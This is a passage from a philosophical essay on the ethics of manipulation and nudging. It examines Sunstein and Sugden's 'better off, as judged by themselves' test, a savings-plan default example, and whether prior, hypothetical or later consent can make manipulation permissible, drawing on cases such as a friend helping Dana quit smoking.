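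Since such cases are unusual, welfarists can also support a general rule against manipulation. Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, thinks welfarists and Kantians can both recognise a moral right against manipulation, though for different reasons. The two groups disagree about the highly manipulative person who is kind and well informed. Sunstein considers such manipulation acceptable on welfare grounds but objectionable on grounds of autonomy and dignity. Renzo, who thinks even a helpful manipulator imposes an end on the target, would agree with that objection.

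### Better off, as judged by themselves

A nudger who relies on the welfare argument has to find out what is good for the people being nudged. Thaler and Sunstein defer to those people's own opinions, saying that nudges should make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein 2017) gives the example of Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's retirement plan would be a terrific idea but has never got round to it. The university starts enrolling its staff automatically, and Edna is very glad.

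The economist Robert Sugden had criticised this test a year earlier in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), arguing that Thaler and Sunstein use the phrase in two senses. Sometimes they mean what economists call a person's latent preferences, which are what she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Sugden discusses a man, Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and sincerely believes that it is sensible. Steering him away from it may be good for his heart, but it is the nudger, not Bill, who thinks he is making a mistake.

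Sugden also doubts that people have latent preferences that others could discover. In Thaler and Sunstein's example, cafeteria customers choose different food when the manager changes the display. If they would still do so after all their errors were corrected, no single choice counts as what they really want.

In the other sense, the person herself admits that she is failing to do what she thinks best. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that the test makes sense here, but he thinks such cases are much less common than nudgers suppose. He imagines asking Jane, who is overweight and usually picks the cream cake, why she ignores the advice of dieticians. She might say that she can't resist the cake, but she might well say that she will eat better when she is older, or that her grandparents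 were fat and lived long lives. These may be bad reasons, but if Jane believes them, she doesn't think she has a problem with self-control.

Sunstein replied that the test was never meant to show that nudging isn't paternalistic. He accepts paternalism about means and compares it to a GPS device, which sets the route but leaves the destination to the driver. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent said they had a self-control issue, large or small.

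Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, was unimpressed by the survey because it covered every area of life and problems of any size, and because its question began with the words "Many people believe", which he calls "a classic nudge in itself". He prefers to look at how many people use devices that restrain them, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900. Even if nobody used it twice, that would be less than 6 per cent of users in a year.

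This doesn't show that Sugden is right either. Many of those users presumably had no gambling problem, and some who did may have been unable to bring themselves to press the button. A firm would learn little from either figure about whether its own staff would welcome a nudge.

### When the influence changes the judgment

The test has a more serious problem when the nudge affects what people think of it. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one. Each default makes her better off as judged by herself, so her employer can't use the test to choose between them.

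The same difficulty arises for Thomas, who is seriously ill and deciding whether to have an operation. His doctor advises him to have it and emphasises how much he could lose by refusing, so he agrees. Thomas would have refused if the doctor had advised against it and emphasised what he could lose by having it. Sunstein supposes that Thomas would be happy with his decision either way.

If we ask people only after the nudge, we reward the nudger for changing their minds, and the most thorough manipulation does best on the test. Sunstein recognises this danger and quotes the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. He concedes that in cases like Mary's and Thomas's the nudger has to study people's welfare more directly, perhaps by finding out what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. But he thinks some nudges can still fail the test.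 Gretchen likes high-calorie meals until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and then she chooses salad and likes that. If she had disliked the salad, the new layout would have failed.

Sugden thinks this still treats people's judgments as more settled than they are. Suppose that shortly before his operation Thomas reads a medical website that emphasises the risks, and now wishes he had refused. Sugden argues that Thomas's opinion depends on how someone has presented the facts, so the doctor can't use it to decide how to present them.

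Sugden seems to be right about this, which is a problem for the welfare argument as a whole. Manipulators were supposed to make up for their ignorance by deferring to the target's judgment. If they have shaped that judgment, they are relying on their own opinion of what is good for her. That opinion may be correct, as in Sunstein's example of Jonathan, who enjoyed talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind, and who now can't imagine why anyone would do it. The danger of talking on the phone while driving makes a good case for those warnings, and Jonathan's gratitude adds little to it. Later approval may matter in other ways, but it is weak evidence of benefit when the influence produced it. What people thought before anyone tried to influence them would be better evidence.

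### An invented example

Lichtenberg cites a retirement plan in which automatic enrolment raised the share of employees saving from 49 to 86 per cent. But we can't tell from these figures how many of the extra savers were better off, or whether it would have been better to ask them.

In an invented example, a firm with 100 workers can either enrol everyone in a savings plan by default or ask each worker first. Sixty workers would gain 10 units of welfare each from the plan, 25 would be unaffected and 15 would lose 8 units each, perhaps because they have expensive debts to pay off. If the firm asks first, 40 of the 60 who would gain sign up and the other 20 never get round to it. The 15 who would lose welfare do not sign up.

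| Workers | Default | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 40 who gain and would sign up | +400 | +400 |
| 20 who gain but wouldn't sign up | +200 | 0 |
| 25 whom the plan doesn't affect | 0 | 0 |
| 15 who lose | −120 | 0 |
| Total | +480 | +400 |

Suppose also that the firm is counting on inertia to keep people in the plan and doesn't tell them. The default is then manipulative on the broad definition, but on the welfare argument it is still better by 80 units.

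This advantage isn't very secure. It would disappear if 10 of the 25 workers the firm thought would be unaffected actually lost 8 units each. The result also depends on how we count dignity. Sunstein, in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, says that we might treat dignity as part of welfare or as a separate value. If it is part of welfare, an indignity worth 0.8 units to each of the 100 workers would cancel the advantage, but if it is a separate value, the table doesn't include it.

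The 15 who lose have a complaint despite the overall gain. Irving could at least tell Tonya that she was better off for what he did to her. The firm can't say this to the 15, because the benefits went to their colleagues. It could point out that they were free to opt out, but it chose the default because it expected people not to. It could also refund their losses, at a cost of 120 units, and then nobody would be worse off. Someone who thinks manipulation wrongs people whatever its results would say that all 100 workers still have a complaint about how the firm treated them. Asking them first would have avoided this, but 20 would have gone without savings that would have benefited them.

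## The argument that prior consent removes the wrong

The firm could instead have asked its workers whether they wanted it to enrol them and rely on their inertia to keep them in the plan. Someone who had been meaning to join for years might well say yes. If she did, she would seem to have no grounds for complaint later, even though the firm would be using the same method that made the default manipulative.

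Wilkinson thinks a person who consents to manipulation might have no complaint. He locates the ethical problem with manipulation in how it works rather than in what it gets people to do, since one can manipulate a person into doing what she would have done anyway. The manipulator takes away her control over her beliefs or actions. Wilkinson finds this in one way worse than coercion, because someone who faces a tax or a punishment can still decide for herself how to respond. But people often know their own weaknesses and want to get around them. If they agree to an influence for that reason, he thinks it may still be manipulation, but it leaves their autonomy "unviolated", so it may not be wrong.

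One step in this argument needs more support. When Dana's friend lies to her about smoking, Dana has no more control over what she believes than if she had never asked for help. If losing control were enough to violate her autonomy, her request would make no difference. So Wilkinson must mean that a manipulator violates someone's autonomy by taking control she hasn't handed over. That seems reasonable. A patient under general anaesthetic controls nothing, but a surgeon who operates with her permission doesn't violate her autonomy.

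Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, also argues that influence can be compatible with autonomy without working by argument. She judges a particular influence by whether it blocks or burdens the person's options, whether the person knows about the influence and its mechanism, and what the person's attitude to it is or would be. Dana's attitude is favourable and she knows that her friend will try something, but she doesn't know the mechanism, because "whatever works" doesn't specify one.

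Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, argues that people have a right not to be deceived that is separate from autonomy. For example, a person can have this right concerning the amount in her bank account even if she has no plans for the money. If Um is correct, Wilkinson can't show that a lie is innocent just by showing that it leaves autonomy intact. But Um also thinks people can waive this right, just as permission can make taking someone's money borrowing rather than stealing.

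This suggests a more robust version of Wilkinson's argument, in which wrongful manipulation infringes a claim the target holds, and her consent waives that claim. This version doesn't depend on any particular theory of why manipulation is wrong, but it assumes that her waiver is valid and that she can waive the claim.

### What makes a waiver valid

Hyams (2011) argues in *When Consent Doesn't Work* that consent is something a person does, so a private wish for help isn't enough. The person must also know that what she is doing counts as consent. Silence can count, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks. But workers who stay in a pension because they never opened the letter haven't consented to a nudge, since they didn't know that silence would mean anything.

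*Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum 2013) gives five conditions for valid informed consent. The person must be capable of autonomous action, receive certain information, understand what she is agreeing to, decide voluntarily, and indicate her consent. Dana indicated her consent when she asked for help, but it is less obvious that she met the other conditions, or how much she consented to.

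How competent Dana has to be depends on what she is agreeing to. Hyams points out that we would let a little girl buy a chocolate mouse but wouldn't treat her consent to surgery as enough. Dana can probably agree to have her friend hide her cigarettes even in the middle of a craving. She would need to be thinking more clearly to agree to let her friend spend a month making her doubt her own judgment.

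Dana's request must also be voluntary. Mandava and Millum think a threat invalidates consent when it leaves a person no reasonable alternative, as a threat with a gun would but a threat to splash her shoes would not. If Dana asked for help only because her husband had threatened to throw her out that night, her request might not count. Hyams adds that earlier wrongdoing can spoil consent. If you push a man down a hole and he then agrees to pay you a million pounds for a rope, he doesn't seem to owe you the money. The case would be somewhat similar if a tobacco company that had lied about addiction sold its customers a manipulative course for quitting.

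Some people go further and say that consent is invalid whenever someone lacks acceptable alternatives, even if nobody has done anything wrong. This would be odd in Dana's case. She may have tried everything else and be terrified of cancer, but if that made her request invalid, the people with the most reason to ask for this kind of help could not authorise it.

Understanding is harder to assess because nobody knows everything about what they agree to. Hyams observes that people tend to treat consent as invalid if the other party deliberately withheld information, but not if the ignorance is the consenter's own fault. Dana could have asked what her friend had in mind, so her ignorance may be her own fault. But suppose her friend had already thought of the story about Dana's son holding pencils like cigarettes, and kept quiet because she expected Dana to object. Then the friend is responsible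 for Dana's ignorance, and can't easily claim that Dana agreed to the story.

It can also be unclear what prior consent covers. Um says that poker players waive their right not to be deceived about one another's cards, so bluffing isn't dishonest, but a player who keeps an extra card up his sleeve is cheating. The rules of poker settle in advance which deceptions are allowed, but no such rules define what Dana agreed to when she said "whatever works." Read literally, her words would cover a forged letter from her doctor, though hardly anyone who says this means that.

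### When knowing the trick spoils it

The obvious remedy, going through the tactics with Dana beforehand, will often make them useless. Um contrasts deception with a biopsy, which a doctor can describe in full before the patient agrees to it. Dana won't believe the story about her son on Thursday if she approved it on Monday. But if her friend doesn't tell her about it, she has approved only a goal, and she might have refused to let anyone involve her son.

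The problem doesn't apply to all manipulation, because much of it doesn't depend on ignorance. Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes influences that bypass a person's reasoning, often without her noticing, from those that work against it by playing on her emotions and desires, which she may notice. In an example from Mandava and Millum, a Hare Krishna devotee hands a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. She has no interest in his cause and may see what he is doing, but she feels bad about walking on with the flower, so she pays. Dana could likewise agree in detail to a guilt trip, or to having her cigarettes locked in a drawer. Experiments are needed to determine how well different kinds of influence work once disclosed, but there is no contradiction in approving a guilt trip and then feeling guilty.

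The difficulty is therefore most serious when the friend has to give Dana a false belief. Even then, Dana can know part of the plan in advance. Suppose they agree that over the next month the friend will tell her ten alarming things about smoking, nine of them true and one invented. Each claim then has a nine in ten chance of being true, so the invented one may frighten Dana almost as much as if she had known nothing about the plan. She knows to expect one lie about smoking, and the friend withholds only which claim it is. However, she will also take the nine true warnings a little less seriously.

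Um suggests something similar for drug trials, in which researchers could tell people that a pill may be either active medication or a sugar pill. Um calls this "disjunctive informing" and says it involves no deception, because the researchers don't try to make anyone believe something the researchers themselves think is false. Dana's friend, however, still tells one lie and needs Dana's permission for it.

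### Consenting to a type of influence

Defenders of Dana's friend can reply that people often consent to a type of influence without knowing the details. A man who buys a ticket for a magic show wants the magician to fool him and would be annoyed if someone explained every trick at the door, so the magician clearly does not wrong him.

A magic show is a poor guide to what Dana's friend may do, because the audience can enjoy a trick while knowing that it is one, and they don't make life decisions based on it. Dana's friend needs her to believe the lie and act on it. If a magician used his tricks to convince a widower that he could speak to the man's dead wife, and the widower started planning his week around these conversations, the fact that the widower had bought a ticket wouldn't excuse the deception.

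Prior consent seems to cover some lies, such as those told before a surprise party. Suppose a woman tells her husband that she would love a surprise party for her fortieth birthday. Weeks later he tells her they are having a quiet dinner with his boss, and she believes him and gets into the car. She couldn't have known about this particular lie in advance, but her earlier request seems to cover it. People have a fairly good idea of which lies are normal before a party, and her request wouldn't cover his telling her that her father had been rushed to hospital, even if that got her to the restaurant faster.

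There are no such customs for frightening a friend out of smoking, so Dana would have to state the limits herself. Her friend's lie may also have to last much longer than the husband's, which comes out when the lights go on and his wife laughs. If Dana quits because of a made-up story and learns the truth two years later, she may be furious or start smoking again.

Hypnosis has the same purpose as Dana's request. A smoker might pay a hypnotist to suggest to her that cigarettes taste of burnt rubber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the power of hypnosis is almost certainly exaggerated in the popular imagination, but if it did work as people picture it, changing what she does without any deliberation on her part, few people would think the hypnotist had wronged her. So it seems a person can authorise someone to change her behaviour by entirely non-rational means. However,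 the smoker knows what the hypnotist will do and roughly what he will say, and he doesn't need to tell her anything false about her health or her family. The example is therefore good evidence that Dana can authorise a guilt trip, but little evidence that she can authorise lies.

### Research participants who agree to deception

Researchers have thought about consent to lies more carefully than most people, because some experiments don't work without lying. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) discusses one example, the "balanced placebo design". Some participants receive a drug and others a placebo. Within each group, the researchers tell some people they are getting the drug and others they are getting the placebo. This separates the drug's chemical effect from the effect of expecting it, but requires the researchers to lie in two of the four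 combinations.

Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, proposed "second order consent", in which researchers tell people before they enrol that the study uses deception. Miller and colleagues call this authorised deception and offer wording for the consent form. Participants read that the investigators "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", that an independent ethics committee has checked that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately, and that the investigator will explain everything at the end.

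Um thinks this is promising but too vague, because a person who agrees to deception about "certain aspects" still knows very little about what she may be wrong about. Um would have the researchers name the subject of the deception, for instance by saying that they may deceive participants about how effective the pills are, but not about anything else.

Wendler and Miller reply to the general worry that "participants never know everything there is to know about any study". That is true, but it matters why they don't know. Um imagines a participant who hates pink and would have stayed away if she had known the colour of the laboratory walls. A researcher who never thought to mention it hasn't been dishonest with her. It is different if he deliberately deceives her because he assumes no reasonable person would mind. Dana's friend also deliberately withholds things, so she can't excuse herself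 by pointing out that patients don't know which stitches their surgeon will use.

Warning people doesn't necessarily ruin the deception. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment by Holmes and Bennett, who told psychology students to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks and then gave them none. Students who had heard beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception reported as much anxiety as the others, and their pulse and breathing were no different. Wiener and Erker gave 68 students transcripts from a rape trial and told them, truly or falsely, what the jury had decided. Half had a consent form saying the researchers might purposely misinform them, but this didn't affect how they assigned responsibility for the rape.

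These results are encouraging but weak. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that psychology students may suspect deception even without a warning, and Holmes and Bennett told the students only that deception happens in a few experiments. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises the concern that people who have agreed to deception will try to guess which part of the study is false, and that knowing about the deception may make them anxious. Dana has more information than the students did, because she knows who will lie to her and what about.

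Like the participants, Dana has agreed to be lied to in a known area and for a purpose she understands, without knowing what the lies will be. Her case is better in one respect, because her friend deceives her for her own sake, while researchers deceive people for the sake of science. It is worse in others, because no committee has looked at the friend's plans and nobody has promised to tell Dana the truth afterwards.

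Dana could arrange some of this herself. She might ask her sister to hear each plan and veto anything Dana would hate, and ask her friend to confess to every lie by Christmas. Clarke argues in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* that although deception is incompatible with informed consent, some people whom researchers deceive can still choose rationally and autonomously to take part. Dana's choice would resemble theirs if someone she trusted knew what she didn't.

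So it seems possible to consent to a type of influence, provided the description is narrow enough that the person can consider the worst thing it might include and still agree. "Frighten me about my lungs, but leave my son out of it" would pass this test. "Whatever works" is too broad, unless Dana wouldn't mind the forged letter. She has probably agreed to nagging, guilt and some exaggeration, which people expect from a friend in this situation, but probably not to the story about her son.

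### Whether the friend still manipulates her

Wilkinson allows that influence may still be manipulation when the target has agreed to it. Someone might say instead that once Dana has agreed, her friend isn't manipulating her. Which description is correct depends on how we define manipulation, and in some cases on how much Dana knows.

| Definition | Dana has agreed to the exact tactic | Dana has agreed only to a type of tactic |
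|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Not manipulation, if she can recognise the tactic when it comes | Still manipulation if she can't easily recognise it |
| Induced mistake (Noggle) | Manipulation if it still leads her into a mistake | Manipulation if it leads her into a mistake |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Manipulation if the friend ignores whether the tactic reveals reasons | The same |
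| A matter of degree (Cohen) | Much less manipulative | Somewhat less manipulative |

If manipulation has to be hidden, there is no manipulation for Dana to permit when she can recognise every tactic. Her consent can make manipulation permissible only when she doesn't know the details, which is also when her consent is most doubtful. Someone who defines manipulation this way can still accept Wilkinson's claim, but can't support it with examples in which the target knew everything.

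On Noggle's account, Dana's consent makes no direct difference. A false belief is false even if she asked for it, and guilt out of proportion to one cigarette is still a mistake. Her consent also doesn't make the mistake good. But people often accept something bad, such as the pain of an injection, for the sake of something better, and the person who gives the injection doesn't wrong them.

Dana's friend is careless in Klenk's sense if she tries to make Dana feel guilty only because guilt works on her, even if Dana had signed a contract. But Dana has told her not to worry about reasons, so it would be strange to blame her for neglecting them. On Klenk's definition, then, an influence can be manipulative without being blameworthy.

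On Cohen's view, Dana's request makes her friend's tactics less manipulative in some respects but not in others. The influence is more transparent if Dana knows the tactic in detail. But her friend still intrudes on Dana's thinking or exploits a psychological weakness, which is more or less what Dana asked her to do.

Mandava and Millum include the absence of consent in part of their definition of manipulation. In what they call motivational manipulation, one person gets another to act on a desire that the other person would reject on reflection as a reason for the act, and so makes his decision less rational "without his consent". Their example is the Australian law that put cigarettes in plain olive green packets, the colour that young people found least appealing. They think this manipulates smokers, though perhaps justifiably. It would follow that a smoker who asked a shopkeeper to put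 her cigarettes in an ugly green box wouldn't be manipulated, although the box would affect her in the same way.

They adopt this definition because they want a word for every non-coercive influence that disrespects autonomy. The definition serves that purpose, but it can't explain why consent matters, because consent is already part of it. For Dana, the choice of word makes little difference, since her friend needs valid permission and needs to stay within it either way.

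### Consent obtained by manipulation

Sometimes the request for help itself results from manipulation. Unlike many medical ethicists, Mandava and Millum think that only deceptive manipulation invalidates consent. They begin with an imaginary Dr Khan, who is having trouble finding patients for a drug trial. A colleague advises him to make patients wait outside his office, and then to put on his white coat and ask them himself, because people don't like to say no to doctors.

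Mandava and Millum think it would be wrong for Dr Khan to do this, but that his patients' consent would be valid. He hasn't lied about the trial, and the patients understand what he is asking and can refuse without serious consequences. By contrast, Bill sells Anne a bicycle after telling her it is in perfect condition, though he knows it is in poor shape. Anne hasn't agreed to buy that bicycle, since she thought she was buying one that worked.

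For Mandava and Millum, whether a lie invalidates consent depends on whether it is about the thing the person agrees to. For example, Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and then pretends to have forgotten his wallet. Peter wrongs John by tricking him into a situation in which paying for both of them is the most reasonable thing to do. But John's consent is valid, because he knows what he is paying for and could have paid only his own half. Mandava and Millum call this circumstantial manipulation.

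Suppose the request wasn't Dana's idea. If her friend got it out of her by inventing a bad test result, it would be invalid. If the friend cried until Dana gave in, Mandava and Millum would presumably say that the friend wronged Dana but that the permission was valid. They would say the same if the friend had lured Dana to a supposed pizza evening where eight worried friends were waiting for her to agree.

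This is plausible when someone agrees to a single thing. The woman with the flower can't come back an hour later and demand her money. It is much less plausible when someone agrees to let another person manipulate her from then on. Suppose a man sulks for weeks until his girlfriend agrees that he may "keep her on track" with her weight by any means he likes. She understands what he wants and could have refused. If her permission is valid, he wronged her by sulking but doesn't wrong her by anything he later does within its terms, so a small amount of manipulation has gained him permission for a large amount.

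Mandava and Millum wrote about people deciding whether to join a study, and they could add a stricter rule for open-ended permissions of this kind. Hyams's account of consent could support one. He argues that paternalism can't explain why threats and fraud invalidate consent, because a person who gives in to a threat may be making the best decision available. He thinks the explanation lies in corrective justice, particularly in whether people may keep what they gain by violating someone's rights. If manipulation violates a right, we could say on similar grounds that the boyfriend may not keep a permission he got by sulking. This reasoning might be too broad, though, because it would also require the devotee to give back the donation.

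Trust raises a related problem. Dana asked this friend because she trusts her, and Mandava and Millum think relying on trust is a perfectly good way to decide as long as the trust is warranted. They imagine a researcher who joins an institute that has improved people's health for years. He mentions the institute at every opportunity so that people will enrol in his own study, which will help only his career. He is manipulating them, even if everything he says about the institute is true. Dana's friend would be doing something similar if she had bet someone £500 that Dana would quit by June. The bet wouldn't make quitting any worse for Dana, but she might have wanted to know about it before saying "whatever works".

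### Claims that people may be unable to waive

Hyams calls limits on what people can consent to "substantive" limits. People disagree about whether anyone can validly consent to torture or death. He mentions Armin Meiwes, the German cannibal tried in 2003 and 2004 over a man who had been willing to be eaten. If some acts are wrong even when the other person is willing, perhaps some manipulation is too.

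A paternalist explanation of such limits is that they stop people from agreeing to things that are rarely or never good for them. This might explain why people can't consent to torture, but not why Dana couldn't consent to a guilt trip about smoking, which could do her a lot of good. So anyone who thinks that Dana can't waive her claim against manipulation needs another argument.

Renzo's objection that manipulation turns a person's reasoning against itself might suggest that consent can't remove the wrong. If we owe people respect as rational beings, perhaps they can't release us from it, any more than Dana could make it respectful to treat her as a machine by asking us to. Um makes a similar point about a servile person who believes she has no rights. Others can still violate her rights, whether or not she minds. But she hasn't waived those rights, since she doesn't know she has them. Dana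 knows she could insist on honesty and has decided not to. Ignoring her decision because a rational being should have chosen differently would also be rather disrespectful.

The argument against relying on prior consent is stronger when the manipulation would damage the ability that gives consent its authority. Dana's consent counts because she can consider what she wants and decide. If she let her friend make her doubt her memory and judgment for years, until she couldn't tell whether she still agreed, her original permission would be a poor excuse. The patient under anaesthetic also loses her ability to decide, but only for an afternoon. So the limit seems to depend on how much of a person's judgment the manipulation affects, how long the effect lasts, and whether she can withdraw. Little of what Dana's friend plans comes close to that limit.

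Dana also can't waive claims that belong to other people. If her friend coaches the boy to cry whenever his mother lights a cigarette, Dana's permission doesn't settle whether this treats the child decently. Miller and colleagues worry about the deceiver too, since someone who lies repeatedly for good reasons may become more willing to lie in general.

Miller and colleagues are most concerned about doctors. In one of the placebo experiments they discuss, 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome were told they would receive drugs of proven effectiveness, but some of the treatments were placebos. Their usual doctor at the clinic carried out the study. Miller and colleagues think even authorised deception is hard to reconcile with medical ethics in such a case, because patients have to be able to believe their own doctor. If Dana had asked her doctor to scare her by whatever means worked, he might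 have had to refuse, although a friend could have agreed to some of it.

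## Consent that is imagined, given afterwards or withdrawn

Unlike Dana, the workers who never opened the letter about their pension didn't ask for help, and neither did the drivers who slow down because of lines painted on the road. Anyone who wants to defend these nudges by appealing to consent needs a substitute for it, usually the claim that people would have agreed if asked, or that they are glad about it now.

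### What people would have agreed to

The philosopher David Enoch (2017) starts *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* with a patient who arrives unconscious at an emergency room and needs a blood transfusion. She can't consent, but she surely would if she were awake, and this seems to make it all right to give her the transfusion.

The standard objection is that hypothetical consent is "no consent at all". Consent changes what other people may do because the person giving it uses a power that belongs to her, and a power she hasn't used changes nothing. A runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal. Imagined consent may also add nothing to the justification. The patient would agree because she wants to live, and that already seems a good enough reason to treat her.

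Enoch replies with the case of a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist who is committed on religious grounds to refusing transfusions. Neither patient has consented, and we can suppose that survival would be equally good for both. Yet there seems to be a moral difference between them, which is naturally described by saying that the first would have consented and the second would have refused. The doctor cares that she would have refused, and he needn't think her religion is true or care which religion it is.

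A third patient would also refuse if he were awake, but only because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may give him the transfusion. The man probably wants to be rid of his fear, whereas the Christian Scientist wants to refuse and to remain someone who refuses. So on this view, hypothetical consent matters when it shows whether a treatment fits a person's deep commitments, the ones she endorses and considers part of who she is. Enoch calls the relevant value non-alienation.

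Enoch distinguishes non-alienation from sovereignty, which is having the final say. Suppose a man's daughter is worried about his health and won't pass him the salt. Salt has little to do with his deep commitments, but if he insists, the decision is his, even if he would have decided differently in other conditions. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can satisfy a concern for non-alienation but never a concern for sovereignty. This is why hypothetical consent can't make sex permissible, and why a dictatorship that suited everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship.

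People can care about being asked even when they would say yes. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Dana might feel the same about a friend who hid her cigarettes uninvited. Even if the friend had correctly predicted that Dana would agree, that wouldn't be much of a defence.

The firm with 100 workers can use Enoch's argument to justify manipulating only those who had meant to join the pension, and it would have to know who they are. Enoch notes that we may not want the state to judge which of its citizens' commitments are deep, and an employer seems no better placed to do so.

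Enoch (2024) argues in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that even the worker who had meant to join loses something. He imagines a man who keeps kosher but struggles to resist bacon, and a cafeteria owner who helps him by keeping it away from eye level. The man can still take the bacon, so he has the final say, and he eats as his commitments require. But he does so partly because of where the owner put the bacon, not simply because he decided to. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke.

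By this reasoning, every effective nudge falls a little short of full autonomy, but that doesn't make every nudge wrong. Enoch suggests that a nudge is pro tanto wrong when the relationship includes a duty not to influence the other person in that way. For example, a woman may owe it to her partner not to wait until after a good dinner, when he is easier to persuade, to bring up the holiday she wants. Enoch thinks many nudges that are open and agreed to are not even pro tanto wrong, but he doesn't say this of nudges that people merely would have agreed to.

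### Whether the nudger could admit it

Another approach is to ask how open the nudger could be. Thaler and Sunstein borrow a "publicity principle" from the philosopher John Rawls, which forbids a government to adopt any policy it could not or would not defend in public. They argue that a government that breaks the principle risks embarrassment if the truth comes out, and that it treats its citizens as tools, much as a liar does.

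Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, argue that passing this test is not enough, because a convinced paternalist may be able and willing to defend deciding what is good for other people. Thaler and Sunstein don't seem to think it is enough either. They object to a government using subliminal advertising even if it announces this in advance, because people can't see such advertising and so can't monitor it. But if invisibility is the problem, it also counts against nudges they like, such as road markings that slow drivers down.

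Hansen and Jespersen prefer to ask whether the person can work out from the nudge itself what it is for and how it works. The words "look right" on a London street pass this test, but a switch to opt-out organ donation fails it. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that being able to see through a nudge is different from being able to resist it. A man who came in for chips may well take them without noticing that somebody had put the salad at eye level.

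The political scientist Keith Dowding and the philosopher Alexandra Oprea propose a hypothetical disclosure test. We imagine that the nudger writes an honest statement of what she is doing and why, including everything relevant, and ask how embarrassed she would be to publish it and whether the people she nudges would feel manipulated when they read it. A canteen could explain without embarrassment that it puts fruit at eye level because people tend to take what they see there and it wants them to eat well. A supermarket might be more embarrassed to explain that it sells the eye-level shelf to the highest bidder. The more an influence depends on nobody reading such a statement, the more manipulative it is. Dowding and Oprea think even the canteen manipulates people slightly if it never tells them what it is doing.

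The manipulator's embarrassment is an odd test, because a shameless advertiser would do better on it than a conscientious nurse. A test based on the target's reaction is harder to cheat on, but that reaction also has to be guessed.

The two tests give different results for the firm's pension. Its managers could easily defend the default at a staff meeting by pointing out that most workers gain and anyone can leave, so it passes the publicity principle. The honest statement would have to go further:

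- We enrolled you because we expect most of you never to get round to leaving.
- Most of you will be better off in the plan.
- If you have expensive debts, you will probably be worse off.

The firm might not mind admitting the first two points, but the third is more awkward. Workers who had been losing money for a year would have good reason to feel manipulated when they read it. The disclosure test reveals this problem because the statement has to include what matters to the people who lose, whereas a firm can often defend a policy in public without mentioning them.

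Neither test shows that anyone agreed to the default. A firm that has written an honest statement could send it, and then at least some of the 15 would leave. Singapore's government similarly writes to citizens and permanent residents over 21 to tell them that the law now counts them as organ donors.

### Thanks afterwards

Suppose the firm sends nothing and asks its workers five years later whether they are glad to be in the plan, and most say yes. As the cases of Mary's health plan and Thomas's operation showed, such answers are poor evidence of benefit if the nudge helped to produce them. The firm might reply that its workers have now approved of what it did, and that this is as good as permission even if it isn't evidence that they benefited.

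One difficulty is that the approval didn't exist when the firm acted. The firm could only predict it, and even a correct prediction wouldn't have given it permission. Thanks can also be a form of forgiveness. Dana could tell a friend who had tricked her into quitting, "I'm glad you did it, but never do that to me again." She would be admitting that the trick helped her while still holding it against her friend.

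Enoch doesn't think later approval explains the difference between his patients. The man who is afraid of needles will probably wake up relieved, and the Christian Scientist will probably be upset. But her religion might forbid her only to accept a transfusion, and not require her to regret having had one. Even if she woke up content, Enoch thinks treating her would have been more objectionable than treating him.

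The more serious problem is that approval produced by the influence itself is poor evidence and no better as permission. The girlfriend of the man who sulked may sincerely thank him after two years of remarks about her weight. But she now judges those remarks by a standard she got from them, and if he had told her she was too thin, she might be thanking him for that instead.

Dismissing every approval that an influence helped to cause would be too strict. A man whose wife drags him to the opera for a year may come to love it, and his gratitude needn't be suspicious. In a later article, *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch starts from the idea that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious, then discusses adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the circumstances they are stuck with. The opera lover and the girlfriend may feel equally sure of their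 opinions, so we have to judge their approval by something other than sincerity.

One check is to compare the approval with what the person valued beforehand. Dana had wanted to stop smoking for years, so when she thanks her friend, she is applying a standard that her friend didn't create. If the girlfriend had never cared about her weight, her approval doesn't rest on such a standard. This check is rather conservative, because the opera lover fails it, and so would anyone whose values had improved. It also doesn't test the earlier values themselves, although years of tobacco advertising may have shaped what a smoker wanted before any health department tried to influence him.

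Another check is to tell the person exactly how the influence worked and see whether she still approves. Dana may be delighted to have quit and then learn that her friend made up the story about her son and the pencils. If she is still glad that her friend told it, her approval covers the method as well as the result. But it is easier to approve of a lie that worked, so we should also want to know what a smoker would think if she had heard a similar lie, panicked about her child for a month and carried on smoking. Likewise, the firm would learn more if it also asked those who had left the plan.

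Full knowledge wouldn't help the girlfriend much, because she heard every remark and already knows what her boyfriend wanted. She might need several months away from him, among people who don't talk about her weight, before her approval meant much.

Approval that passes these checks comes too late to authorise what has already happened, but it can authorise the next occasion. Dana now knows what her friend is prepared to do, and she can say, "If I start again, do the same thing." This would be ordinary prior consent, and much better informed than "whatever works".

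### Ulysses and the drawer

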